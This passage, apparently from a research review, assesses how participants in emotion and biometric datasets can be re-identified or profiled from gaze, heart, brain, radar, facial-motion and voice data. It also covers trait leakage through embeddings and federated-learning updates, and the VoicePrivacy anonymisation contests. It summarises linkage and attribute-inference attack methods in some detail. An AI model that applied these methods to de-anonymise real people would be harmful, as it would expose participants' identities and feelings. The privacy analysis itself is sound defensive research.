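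Lohr and Komogortsev tested their network on the 59 people who took part in the sixth round, about a year after the first, and trained it on the other 263. Given five seconds of gaze data from reading in each of two same-day sessions, the network correctly identified 53 of 58 participants, with an EER of 3.7%. For the two video tasks, the EERs were 3.4% and 5.5%. Aziz and Komogortsev used recordings of 105 people following a jumping dot. Before applying their gaze-masking method, they correctly identified 86 of them (82%), with an EER of 9.4%.

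People can still be recognised by their gaze well beyond a single day. When Lohr and Komogortsev compared reading from the first round with reading from later rounds, the EER rose to between 6% and 9%, but it did not keep rising with time. It was 8.6% in the second round, 6.1% after about a year and 7.7% after 37 months. The 37-month figure comes from 13 people, so it amounts to one missed match. All these tests used only five seconds of gaze, and longer recordings would probably give fewer errors.

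The team also reduced the number of samples per second to imitate cheaper trackers, and retrained the network each time.

| Samples per second | EER with 5 seconds of reading | EER with 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 125 | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| 31.25 | 23.4% | 5.1% |

With fewer than 60 people, one extra missed match changes the error rate by almost two percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little. But the table shows that a longer recording can largely make up for a slow tracker.

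An attacker may have to use a network trained on people and equipment from another laboratory. Lohr and Komogortsev tried this with JuDo1000, a dataset of 150 people who followed a jumping dot in sessions at least a week apart. The network, trained only on GazeBase, had an equal error rate (EER) of 12% with five seconds of gaze and 2.7% with 60 seconds. When false matches were limited to one in 10,000, it missed 24% of true matches even with 60 seconds of gaze.

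Replacing the gaze sequence with derived features does not reliably protect participants either. An earlier statistical method that uses measurements of fixations and saccades had an EER of 2.0% for 149 GazeBase participants who read for about a minute. *Through the looking glass* (Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis, 2026) used similar measurements to study loss of anonymity in GazeBaseVR, a public dataset of 407 people recorded in a VR headset.

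### Lensless eye cameras

Some future eye trackers may use cameras without a lens. In these cameras, a patterned mask spreads the light from each point over the whole sensor, so the image looks like noise to a person. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested whether such images hide a person's identity. They simulated the camera by applying a mask's pattern to ordinary eye images of 36 people from OpenEDS, a dataset recorded inside headsets. The attacker trained on 75 labelled images of each person, then tried to identify who was in another 25 images of each. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

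| What the attacker receives | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary eye image | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless image | 96.7% |
| Embedding of 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The same embedding compressed to 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| 8 numbers from a network trained separately to estimate gaze | 77.5% |
| Estimated gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |

Compressing the embedding to eight numbers did little to prevent identification. Rounding the gaze direction to a zone roughly halved the attacker's success and increased the average gaze error only from 7.1 to 7.4 degrees. But the attacker could identify people 62.1% of the time from the remainder, the difference between the exact direction and the centre of the zone. A device that sends only the zone to an app but keeps the remainder in a log still stores identifying data.

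These rates are weak evidence of whether an attacker could recognise the same person on another day, because all of a person's images come from one sequence, in which the headset's position and the lighting hardly change. Six numbers describing the brightness and position of the eye image identified people 95.5% of the time. Accuracy on lensless images was 99.7% when Vimalkanth and Mitra mixed training and test images at random, but 91.5% when they separated the two sets by the largest possible gap. The gaze results have a similar problem, because half the participants looked at no more than two of the zones.

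The experiment is still relevant to a laboratory that gives each clip its own code so that nobody can group one participant's clips. If the clips come from a single session and include eye images, an attacker who had identified the participant in one clip could probably find that person's other clips.

### How far the results apply to emotion datasets

None of these experiments used an emotion dataset. The closest is *EyeSeeIdentity*, in which 39 people looked at their own photos, other people's photos and random images from the internet. A machine-learning program told the participants apart with 85% accuracy. The study relied partly on the idea that people respond more emotionally to pictures from their own holidays, and that this shows in their gaze. Participants in emotion datasets usually all watch the same clips, so this clue would be weaker or absent.

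The egoEMOTION and AFFEC datasets are about the size of the GazeBase test groups, in which the network correctly identified 91% of 58 people and 82% of 105. The egoEMOTION glasses record 90 samples a second. Based on the GazeBase table, five seconds of gaze at that rate would give an EER between 9% and 16%, and a minute would give about 3.5%. The egoEMOTION dataset has more than an hour per participant. However, these estimates rely on thinned-out recordings from a precise laboratory tracker, which do not reproduce the errors of a wearable one. In GazePro, 20 seconds of corrected gaze from one eye gave an EER of 8.5%.

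The effect of emotion on gaze recognition is unknown. Anger and sadness make voices harder to match, and strong feelings might also change how people move their eyes. GazePro participants laughed or made angry and sad faces during some tasks, but the study gives no separate results for these, and a posed expression differs from a real feeling.

In *Ocular Authentication*, Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2025) recognised GazePro participants better by combining uncalibrated gaze data with images of the eye region than by using either alone. Emotion datasets that include eye video therefore put their participants at greater risk of re-identification than those with only gaze angles.

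Suppose a headset maker had gaze recordings of 1,000 customers in their twenties living near Zurich, including all 43 egoEMOTION participants. At a false match rate of one in 50,000, the longest-trained GazePro network that used only corrected gaze would find about 23% of the participants, or ten people, and make about one wrong match. This assumes the network works as well across different devices and days as it did within a single session, which is unlikely. A university laboratory would have fewer recordings but might know more about the participants, since students often take part in several studies and the laboratory may have their names from consent or payment forms.

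## Laboratory experiments on linking heart, brain and skin signals to people

Smartwatch companies, hospitals and university laboratories hold heart recordings under people's names, and clinics and laboratories hold brain recordings. Someone with access to these could compare them with the body signals in emotion datasets such as StressID, AFFEC and egoEMOTION. Several experiments report identification rates above 90%, but some compare two parts of one recording, which is much easier than recognising the same person on another day.

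### Heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small wave, a tall spike and another wave. Their size and timing depend on the heart's shape, its position in the chest and the path the electrical signal takes through it, all of which differ from person to person. They also depend on where the electrodes are placed. A photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor, found in most smartwatches, shines light into the skin and measures how the reflection changes as blood pulses through the vessels.

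In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who has ECG recordings of known people and looks for those people in public data. The team combined five public collections. Their summary mentions 109 participants, but the collections add up to 106, of whom 84 come from collections of patients with heart rhythm disorders or heart failure. The attack has four steps:

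1. Software converts every recording to 250 samples per second and cuts it into eight-second pieces.
2. A neural network divides each piece into 100 short patches and computes an embedding from the patches and the relations between them.
3. A final layer converts the embedding into a probability for each person the attacker knows, and the attacker picks the most probable one.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, the attacker labels the piece "unknown". The threshold is a chosen percentile of the probabilities that the network gives its best guesses on recordings of known people.

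An attacker with full knowledge, who trained on data from everyone in the public dataset, labelled 86% of pieces correctly. An attacker with partial knowledge, who had recordings of only some participants and didn't know which ones, labelled 74% correctly, or 72% when the team added artificial noise. The 85% in the paper's summary is close to the full-knowledge result, although the summary describes attackers with partial knowledge.

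Wang and colleagues also report how often the attack confused known people with strangers.

| Threshold | Strangers mistaken for a known person | Known people labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 12.8% |

These figures do not fit the method. A higher threshold cannot reduce the errors in the last column, so the figures cannot all come from one network with only the threshold changed.

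Even the lowest error rates would leave an attacker with many wrong names. Suppose the attacker knows ten of the 60 participants in an emotion dataset and tests one piece of each participant's recording. The attack would name about nine of the ten, but it would also wrongly name about eight of the 50 strangers.

The attacker's recordings came from the same collections as the targets, so the experiment did not test whether a smartwatch ECG can be matched to a laboratory one. The collections also differ in equipment, original sampling rate and participants' health, and the network may have used these differences to narrow down the candidates. Healthy students, who make up much of the emotion datasets, could be harder to tell apart.

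### Wristband recordings from WESAD

WESAD is a widely used stress and emotion dataset of 15 people. Participants sat quietly, watched funny videos and took a standard stress test while wearing sensors on the chest and wrist. In *Slice it up*, Lange, Christen and colleagues (2023) tried to identify participants from the wristband data, which contains pulse (PPG), skin conductance, skin temperature and movement.

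They cut a sample from the middle of one person's recording and discarded a short stretch on either side. They then compared the sample with what remained of all 15 recordings, using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses one sequence in time to align it with another, and adds up the differences that remain:

DTW(C, Q) = min_φ Σ d(c_i, q_j)

Here φ is an alignment of the two sequences, and the sum runs over the pairs of points it matches. The best version of the attack cut each recording into slices as long as the sample and found the slice closest to the sample. It correctly identified all 15 participants from samples of only 16 seconds.

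This is weak evidence that the wristband signals identify a person. Before matching, Lange and colleagues reduced the number of data points by a factor of 1,000. The data had 64 points per second, so a 16-second sample shrank to a single value per signal, which cannot contain the shape of a heartbeat. The attack may have found a nearby moment in the same recording, when temperature and skin conductance had hardly changed. In a variant where some people were missing from the dataset, the attack on WESAD worked best when it accepted only matches with a distance of zero. Real sensors would rarely produce identical values at two separate moments, so part of the sample may have remained in the data it was matched against.

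Skin conductance depends on room temperature and electrode contact as well as sweating. Lange and colleagues consider pulse and movement the riskiest of the four wristband signals. They looked for one set of signal weights that worked best for every version of the attack, on WESAD and on artificial data, and it gave pulse twice the weight of skin conductance. The evidence that skin conductance can identify a person over time is therefore weaker than the evidence for heart signals. Emotion also seems to affect identification, as it does with voices. In the less successful versions of the attack, samples recorded while people were calm worked almost 29% better than those recorded under stress.

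Matching within a session can still be a threat if someone else recorded the same session. If a participant wears their own smartwatch during a study and it stores the time of each heartbeat, the watch's maker has the same sequence of longer and shorter gaps between beats as the dataset. The maker could look for that sequence in the dataset without knowing any permanent features of the person's heartbeat.

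### Brain activity on different days

Brain recordings (EEG) have a similar problem. If the electrode cap sits slightly further forward than usual, or one electrode has poor contact, the recordings are affected for the whole session. A network trained and tested on the same session may learn to recognise the position of the cap instead of the person. It is fairer to train the network on recordings from one day and test it on recordings from another.

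*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) cites earlier findings that the background of an EEG signal differs between people and stays stable across sessions. This background generally weakens at higher frequencies, falling roughly as 1/f^χ, where f is the frequency and χ sets the steepness. Peaks at certain frequencies rise above it and change more with what the person is doing. Lin, Wu and Jung removed the background from recordings before passing them to three large EEG models. For two models, a simple classifier then became 9 to 19 percentage points worse at recognising people from the embeddings. The third model showed no measurable change, so the background is not the only identifying part of the signal.

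Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, trained attackers on one session and tested them on another. They used two public datasets, in which nine and 54 people imagined moving parts of their body. Their main attackers used the covariance matrix C = (1/t) X Xᵀ, where X holds the signal from each electrode at t moments. Each entry of C measures how strongly the signals from two electrodes vary together. The table gives the share of single trials, each a few seconds long, that the attackers assigned to the right person.

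| What the attacker uses | Nine people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between electrodes, best of five methods | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Signal strength at each electrode | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| The signal itself, with a neural network | 94.4% | 79.1% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% | 1.9% |

An attacker who knows that several trials belong to one person can combine them. One such method raised accuracy among the 54 people from 82.5% with one trial to 90.7% with fifty, and among the nine people it reached 100%.

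For comparison, Muhaimin and Nagarajan repeated a published experiment that identified the same 54 people within a single session, and got 99.78%. The two experiments used different methods, so the nine-point difference is only a rough guide to how much a new session matters.

Some attacks work less well. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), Meng, Jiang and colleagues also tested 54 people across two sessions, with recordings from three tasks mixed together. Their three neural networks scored 26%, 35% and 49%. According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), identification can also become harder even a few days after the first recording. An EEG attack's success evidently depends heavily on the method and the task.

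Imagining a hand movement is also very different from watching a sad film. The emotion dataset SEED would allow a closer test. *Physiological Prior-Driven Label Enhancement for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes SEED as containing EEG from 15 people who each watched film clips in three sessions about a week apart. An attacker could train an identification model on the first session and test it on the third. The same paper describes a second dataset, SEED-IV, as having the same 15 participants. If so, matching their EEG across the two datasets would give an attacker up to six sessions per person, with labels for fear and sadness that SEED lacks.

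Differences between people's EEG signals can also make emotion recognition look more accurate than it is. Lin and colleagues discuss a stress dataset of 17 people, 14 of whom have the same stress label in all their recordings. An earlier study had put recordings of the same people in both the training and the test data, so a model could get most labels right by recognising the person instead of detecting stress. That study reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on the best of four random splits and 67% on the worst. When Lin and colleagues tested only on people who were not in the training data, eight models scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing.

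### Speech and wearable sensors combined

Emotion datasets often contain several signals from each participant, which might identify people better together than separately. In *Toward Privacy-Enhancing Ambulatory-Based Well-Being Monitoring*, Pranjal, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) studied 212 hospital workers who wore sensors in daily life for four weeks. Each day's data consisted of 69 derived features, 29 from the voice and 40 from measurements of the body, sleep and activity. Two standard classifiers, trained on 80% of the days and tested on the rest, identified the right worker 81% and 93% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

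These rates come from all the features together. The study gives no separate result for speech or for the wearable sensors, so it does not show how much each contributed or whether combining them helped. It does list the 20 features that differed least between workers, of which eleven describe the voice, eight describe sleep and one is the daily step count. With these 20 alone, the classifiers still identified 16% and 50% of days correctly, so features that are weakly identifying on their own can identify people when combined.

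The test days were different from the training days, which is an advantage over WESAD, but both came from the same few weeks. The team also replaced each missing value with the average over all workers, which may have helped the classifiers. Someone who rarely wore the sleep tracker would have had the same average values on most days, and a classifier could have learned to recognise that person by those values.

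### Radar and the claim of privacy

Some researchers propose radar as a more private way to measure emotion. For *An emotion recognition dataset using millimeter wave radar and physiological reference signals*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 students aged 19 to 25 while they watched 18 film clips. A radar on the desk, 60 to 90 centimetres from each student's chest, measured movements caused by breathing and heartbeat. Because the radar records no face or voice, the team describes it as "eliminating privacy leakage risks".

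The radar measures changes in the phase of the reflected wave. If the chest moves by Δd, the phase changes by Δφ = 4πΔd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 60 GHz the wavelength is five millimetres, so a movement of a tenth of a millimetre changes the phase by about 14 degrees. This is sensitive enough to detect heartbeats, and the radar's heart rates differed from those of a fingertip pulse sensor by an average of 2.8 beats per minute.

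Cai, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the students from these signals. Other teams have identified people by radar. Kobayashi and Sakamoto (2026), in *Radar-Based Identification of Individuals Using Heartbeat Features*, measured six people from 1.5 metres away, in morning and afternoon sessions on five days. They tested each session with a classifier trained on the other sessions. It was right for 97.7% of one-minute recordings and 91% of five-second ones, compared with 17% for guessing. Using separate sessions makes this a better test than one on a single recording, but with only six people it provides little evidence about larger groups.

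In *Non-contact human identification through radar signals using convolutional neural networks*, Foronda-Pascual, Camara and Peris-Lopez (2025) also reached 97.7%, with 30 people who lay still for at least ten minutes. The training and test data probably came from the same recording, so the result may partly reflect each person's position. They also tested breath-holding, straining and tilting the body, which change the heartbeat. The classifier gave 82% of its answers with high confidence, and 98.6% of those were correct.

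Radar does not record a face or voice that an acquaintance would recognise, but the evidence contradicts the claim that it eliminates the risk of re-identification, at least for an attacker who has radar recordings of the same people. Few attackers have these today. However, the dataset also includes the students' fingertip pulse and skin conductance, which an attacker could try to match with recordings from a more common device.

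One of the students can be identified even more simply, without analysing any signal. The published files list each participant's age, gender, dominant hand and experiment date, and only one of the 15 is left-handed. Anyone who knows that a left-handed friend took part can find that friend's file and read how they rated their feelings after all 18 clips.

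## Laboratory experiments on inferring emotion and other traits

An emotion dataset can also affect people who aren't recorded in it. Developers use the labelled recordings to train a model that estimates emotion, which can then be used on recordings of anyone. A company could run it on customers' calls, on the eye and head movements that a headset sends to its maker, or on the facial movements of an avatar. The company does not need to know who these people are, and they may never learn that it estimated their emotions.

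### Applying a model to new recordings

A developer trains the model by converting each recording into features or an embedding and adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels. The model's user converts a new recording in the same way and takes the most probable emotion as the prediction. This works best when the new recordings resemble the training recordings in equipment, language and situation.

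Laboratory results often depend on having several recordings of each person. Jammot and colleagues rescaled each egoEMOTION participant's features using that person's own lowest and highest values before predicting how pleasant or intense a feeling was. A company could do the same with a year of someone's calls, but a stranger with one voice message would not know that person's range.

### Speech

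The usual score for emotion recognition from speech is unweighted average recall (UAR). *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) defines it as UAR = (R₁ + … + R_N) / N, where R_i is the share of recordings with emotion *i* that the recogniser labels correctly and N is the number of emotions. The score gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. In the improvised part of IEMOCAP, 1,099 of the 2,943 turns with one of four common labels are neutral and 289 are angry. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right 37% of the time, but its UAR would be 25%, the same as guessing.

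The contest's recogniser has an unweighted average recall (UAR) of about 71% on unaltered IEMOCAP speech from actors who were not in its training data. The organisers use it to check whether voice anonymisers preserve emotion, one of the contest's aims.

Emotion would be harder to infer from real calls than from the test recordings. Under *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), the test keeps only four of IEMOCAP's nine emotions and counts excitement as happiness. Other researchers make different choices, and Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) found in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* that these differences make published IEMOCAP results hard to reproduce.

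Scores also depend on the dataset. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, used one simple network to classify the same four emotions in three datasets, always testing on new speakers. The UAR was 61% to 65% on IEMOCAP and 64% to 74% on CREMA-D, but only 47% to 54% on MSP-Improv, a collection of improvised scenes designed to capture more natural emotion.

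### Eyes, head and body signals

Jammot and colleagues trained a model to predict which of nine emotions an egoEMOTION participant had reported as strongest after a task, and separate models to predict whether ratings of pleasantness, intensity and control were high or low. They tested each model on a person who was not in its training data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

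| Signals | Nine emotions | High or low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Heart (ECG) | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Breathing | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Skin conductance | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Heart, breathing and skin together | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Gaze direction | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Pupil size | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Head movement | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| All signals from the glasses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.75 |

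For the nine emotions, the glasses did almost twice as well as the body sensors, and adding the body sensors to the glasses did not improve the results. Jammot and colleagues conclude that head-worn devices give better estimates than physiological signals. The glasses include one physiological sensor, which measures the pulse at the nose, but it scored only 0.12 by itself.

Head movement was the best single signal, but it may partly reflect the task instead of the feeling, because people move differently when they write a sad letter and when they take blocks from a tower. Jammot and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that head movement predicted emotion better during the video clips, when everyone was doing the same task. However, all participants watched the same nine clips. Pupils shrink when a clip is bright, and the eyes and head may follow the action on screen, so a model could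 identify the clip and predict the emotion that most people reported after it.

The same recordings revealed little about personality. The F1 score was 0.57 with the glasses and 0.59 with everything, compared with 0.53 for guessing.

In *Through the Eyes of Emotion*, Yang, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested models on different videos as well as different people. At Delft University of Technology, 26 people watched emotional videos in a virtual-reality headset that recorded gaze and pupil size and filmed the skin, eyelids and eyebrows around each eye. The first 20 people watched one set of 14 videos, and the other six watched a different set of 14. The models classified one or two seconds of data as one of seven emotions, including neutral.

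| What the model is tested on | Gaze and pupil size | Video of the eye region | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, with no examples from them | 31% | 45% | 52% |
| People who supplied a few examples from the same videos | 49% | 82% | 85% |
| People who supplied a few examples from other videos | 25% | 55% | 71% |
| Six new people and new videos, with up to five examples per emotion | 18% | 55% | 62% |

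Random guessing among seven emotions would be right 14% of the time. But happiness makes up about 25% of the main study's labelled data, so a program that always answered "happiness" would do as well as gaze and pupil size did in the third row. These two signals need longer recordings, and with 15 seconds of data they gave 40% accuracy for new people.

The model's initial training included other people's reactions to the videos in the third row, which Yang and colleagues describe as unseen. The videos in the last row were new to the initial model, but the examples and the test data could come from the same videos. A headset maker would usually face a new customer, new content and no labelled examples, and none of the four tests covers that combination. The tests also left out the part of each emotional video before the participant reported a fairly strong feeling.

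### Facial movement behind an avatar

Some headsets film the wearer's face and convert the video into blendshapes, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that record how far each part of the face has moved from its resting position. Other users' devices receive these numbers instead of the video and apply them to an avatar, which may look nothing like the wearer.

For *FacialMotionID* (2025), Castro, Hanisch and colleagues recorded this data from 116 people with three types of headset, in up to three sessions about a week apart. Participants read words and nursery rhymes aloud and imitated a happy, an angry and a frightened emoticon. A model trained on 80% of the participants recognised the expression in 86% of the others' recordings, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 59% with eye movements alone and 58% with head movements alone.

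Castro and colleagues imagine a virtual shop whose owner secretly records visitors' avatars to find out which products they like. Their experiment shows that the owner could detect a deliberate smile, but it does not test whether the owner could tell if visitors liked a product, because participants posed every expression on request and nobody measured what they felt.

The model also identified with 96% accuracy which of six texts a person was reading. Castro and colleagues warn that people who mute their microphone but leave face tracking on might reveal what they are saying. Inferring what someone says in an ordinary conversation would be much harder than choosing among six known texts.

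A generic avatar does not reliably hide the wearer's identity either. Models using facial movement identified the wearer in up to 98% of recordings when the training data came from the same sessions. When trained on the first two sessions and tested on the third, they identified the wearer in at most 43%, compared with 4% by chance. Larger collections of headset data can be more revealing. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment that identified players of a virtual-reality game among more than 50,000 people with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head and hand movement.

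The attempt to infer other traits failed. Results for personality and level of English were no better than always giving the most common answer. For sex, the best-known of the three models was right 67% of the time, while the most common answer would have been right 81% of the time. Castro and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reverse the model's answers, but that would lower its accuracy to 33%.

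### Gender in embeddings made to recognise people

Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, found more evidence that the embeddings devices use to verify identity also contain information about unintended traits. They tested 11 models on nine datasets covering voice, eye movements, typing or touchscreen use, and walking. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to guess gender from the embeddings, then tried four methods of suppressing this information.

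The table shows some of the results. The "after" columns show results for the method that left the least information about gender. A low EER is desirable here because the device is supposed to recognise its owner.

| Behaviour and model | Gender guessed correctly, before | After | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ECAPA-TDNN | 86.1% | 52.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Voice, WavLM | 94.8% | 57.0% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
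| Eye movements, Eye Know You Too on GazeBase | 77.8% | 69.9% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Touchscreen use, BehaveFormer on FETA | 62.0% | 50.0% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Typing, BehaveFormer on KeyRecs | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.5% | 35.5% |
| Walking, FG-FCN on NUS-IGD | 70.4% | 58.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The best method for voice was adversarial. One network rebuilds the embedding while a second predicts gender from the result, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail while preserving the speaker's identity.

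Khan and colleagues attribute the differences to how each embedding stores gender. If gender affects only a few directions in the embedding, a method can remove those and keep the rest, but if the same directions also distinguish individuals, removing them makes the device worse at recognising its owner. They infer this from the suppression results, one of which conflicts with their conclusion that typing and touchscreen embeddings resist all four methods. On FETA, the adversarial method removed the measurable information about gender with little loss in recognition performance.

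Their statement that every model leaks gender is also too strong. Two gait models scored 50.2% and 50.6%, no better than guessing. Another model scored 56.9% on a gaze dataset in which 55 of the 96 people are men, but always answering "man" would be right about 57% of the time if the test group had the same mix. That model's score rose to 79.2% after treatment with one of the suppression methods, so developers need to test a method on their own embeddings before relying on it.

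Makers of emotion datasets often publish participants' gender, so leaking it matters more to someone who unlocks a device with their voice or eyes and has told the company nothing else. Khan and colleagues did not test for emotion, but the voice experiments found that speaker embeddings contain some information about that too.

### Traits revealed by model updates

Federated learning lets a company train a model while the recordings stay on people's devices. Each round has three steps:

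1. A central server sends the current model to a selection of devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own recordings and returns the changed parameters, or the gradients from which the server can compute the changes.
3. The server combines the results. In the version called FedAvg, it computes the weighted average θ_new = Σ (n_k / N) θ_k, where θ_k is the model from device *k*, n_k is the number of recordings on that device and N is the total.

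In 2021, Feng and colleagues showed that these updates can reveal a speaker's gender to anyone who sees them, including the server's operator. Their attacker imitates the federated process by training emotion recognisers on public datasets, and records each update with the speaker's gender. The attacker then trains a second network to predict gender from an update and applies it to updates from strangers.

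The attack correctly inferred gender from 79% to 95% of updates from IEMOCAP, 70% to 87% from CREMA-D and 80% to 97% from MSP-Improv, compared with about 50% by chance. The CREMA-D result is the most informative because it covers 91 speakers. The other two datasets have ten and twelve speakers, and the team split each speaker's recordings across ten simulated devices.

Most of the information came from the network's first layer. In one IEMOCAP test, the first layer alone gave 89% accuracy, the second 60% and the third 58%. For a single recording, the gradient for the weight between input feature *j* and first-layer unit *i* is δ_i x_j, where x_j is the feature and δ_i is an error signal. The gradients for one unit are therefore a scaled copy of the recording's features. The team had rescaled each speaker's features to have the same average and spread, so men's lower average pitch alone cannot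 explain the leak.

Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, added random noise to each update before it left the device. They used differential privacy, in which a number ε limits how much one person's data can change what the device sends. With ε = 50, the attack's score on IEMOCAP fell from 82.5% to 51.7%, while the UAR for emotion fell only from 61.6% to 60.7%. On CREMA-D the attack still reached 69.3%. An attacker who saw several updates from the same device regained much of the lost accuracy, probably because independent noise averages out. The formal guarantee was also weak, because they set δ, the normally small probability that the limit is allowed to fail, to 0.5.

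Later work shows that updates to models built for other purposes can also reveal emotion. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) attacked three speech-to-text models. The attacker sees a model before and after a device has trained it on one sentence, and has similar models trained on public speech with known labels. The attacker summarises each model by the average, spread, minimum and maximum of every block of parameters, then picks the label whose typical values are closest.

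With Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI, the attack distinguished calm from angry speech 83% of the time, happy from sad 75% and calm from fearful 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the other two models, most emotion results were near chance. These tests used 24 actors who all spoke the same sentence, which makes emotion easier to isolate than in everyday speech.

The attack inferred gender correctly only 46% to 64% of the time, but it was right 94% to 100% of the time for age group and 80% to 100% for native or foreign accent. Al-Ali and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training data. A model already trained on many men and women changes little when trained on another, but an unfamiliar accent causes a larger and more distinctive update. In a test with ten accents, the attack was right at least 90% of the time for each. After the team trained the shared model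 on 137 recordings of those accents, the attack's accuracy was no higher than 20% for any of them. Five other accents that the model had not been trained on remained easy to recognise.

*VoxGuard* (2025) proposes a formal way to measure such leaks, based on how much a system's output changes when one attribute of the speaker, such as gender or accent, changes. Because attributes often occur together, it also proposes a looser version that compares groups of speakers.

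### The dispute over validity

All these emotion scores measure agreement with a label, which may not match what the person felt. IEMOCAP's labels are observers' ratings, and Castro and colleagues used posed faces. The egoEMOTION participants labelled their own emotions, but only after each task, when they may have misremembered them.

Speech tests also leave out many difficult cases. At least five people label each clip in MSP-Podcast, and *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains that the test set excludes clips without an agreed emotion. A company that analyses calls cannot exclude ambiguous sentences. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) keeps some of the disagreement by training a model on the share of raters who chose each emotion. Such a model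 predicts how listeners would label a clip, which is a more modest aim than detecting what the speaker feels.

Critics also question whether outward signs reliably reveal emotion. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) write in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* that most emotion-recognition systems rely on the disputed theory that six basic emotions cover all human emotional experience. They cite studies in which these systems could not reliably read emotion from faces and made different errors depending on people's gender, race, age or disability. They also report that some developers describe systems that work well on only one dataset. Researchers disagree about how far culture shapes emotional expression, and none of the emotion experiments above trained a model on people from one culture and tested it on people from another.

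Weak inference arguably limits the harm, because an employer or advertiser who cannot detect feelings reliably has less power over people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are angry, and a recogniser labels 70% of each of four emotions correctly and spreads its errors evenly across the other three. It will mark 35 of the angry calls as angry, but also 95 of the others, so only about one in four of the calls it marks as angry will be angry.

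This is less reassuring if the employer collects many recordings of each person. With the same recogniser, a worker who is angry in 5% of 1,000 calls would trigger about 130 warnings, and one who is angry in 15% would trigger about 190. The employer could tell the two workers apart even though most of the warnings are wrong.

The other conclusion is that a wrong inference is harmful in itself. More recordings do not correct an error that recurs for the same person. If a recogniser classifies a worker's ordinary voice as angry, every call adds to the false record, and the worker may find it hard to prove what they felt. Accurate inference is also risky, because a company that knows how someone feels can use this to influence their decisions.

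Technical work on privacy rarely deals with either problem. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that propose privacy protections for emotion recognition. The researchers treated the recordings as sensitive in 39 of these papers, but considered the sensitivity of the inferred emotions in only six. Only two of the proposed methods are designed to stop a system from inferring emotion. Most of the others protect the recording or the person's identity but still let the operator estimate how that person feels.

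## Contests between voice anonymisers and attackers

Voice anonymisation is one of the most heavily tested protections for emotional speech. It alters a recording to hide the speaker while keeping the words and, in some designs, the emotion. Since 2020, researchers in France, Japan and other countries have organised the VoicePrivacy challenges, in which teams build anonymisers and the organisers measure how well an attacker can recognise the speakers. The first contest required teams to preserve the words and a natural sound, the 2022 contest added intonation, and the 2024 contest added emotion. In 2025 the organisers had teams compete as attackers instead. The 2026 contest has a stronger attacker and a second track for several languages.

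### The rules

Tomashenko and colleagues describe the test as a game between a user and an attacker. The user wants to share speech that software can still transcribe and analyse for emotion, and the attacker wants to know who is speaking. The game has four steps:

1. The user runs every clip through an anonymiser, which outputs the same words in the voice of a pseudo-speaker. This voice may be artificial and belong to nobody.
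2. The attacker obtains the altered clips, several enrolment recordings of each known speaker and a copy of the anonymiser.
3. The attacker computes a similarity score for pairs of an altered clip and a known speaker.
4. From the scores, the organisers calculate the equal error rate (EER), for which chance is 50%.

The organisers also run the altered clips through an emotion recogniser and a speech-to-text program, both trained on unaltered speech. They measure the recogniser's unweighted average recall (UAR), for which chance is 25%, and the speech-to-text program's word error rate, WER = (N_sub + N_del + N_ins) / N_ref. The numerator counts the words that the program replaces, omits or adds, and N_ref is the number of words the speaker said.

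The anonymiser must process each clip separately, without information on which clips come from the same person. It can assign a new random pseudo-speaker to each clip or the same one to every clip. If each person had their own pseudo-speaker, an attacker could group that person's clips by voice.

Teams compete in four categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Within each category, the organisers rank the anonymisers once by word error rate and once by emotion score.

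### What the attacker knows

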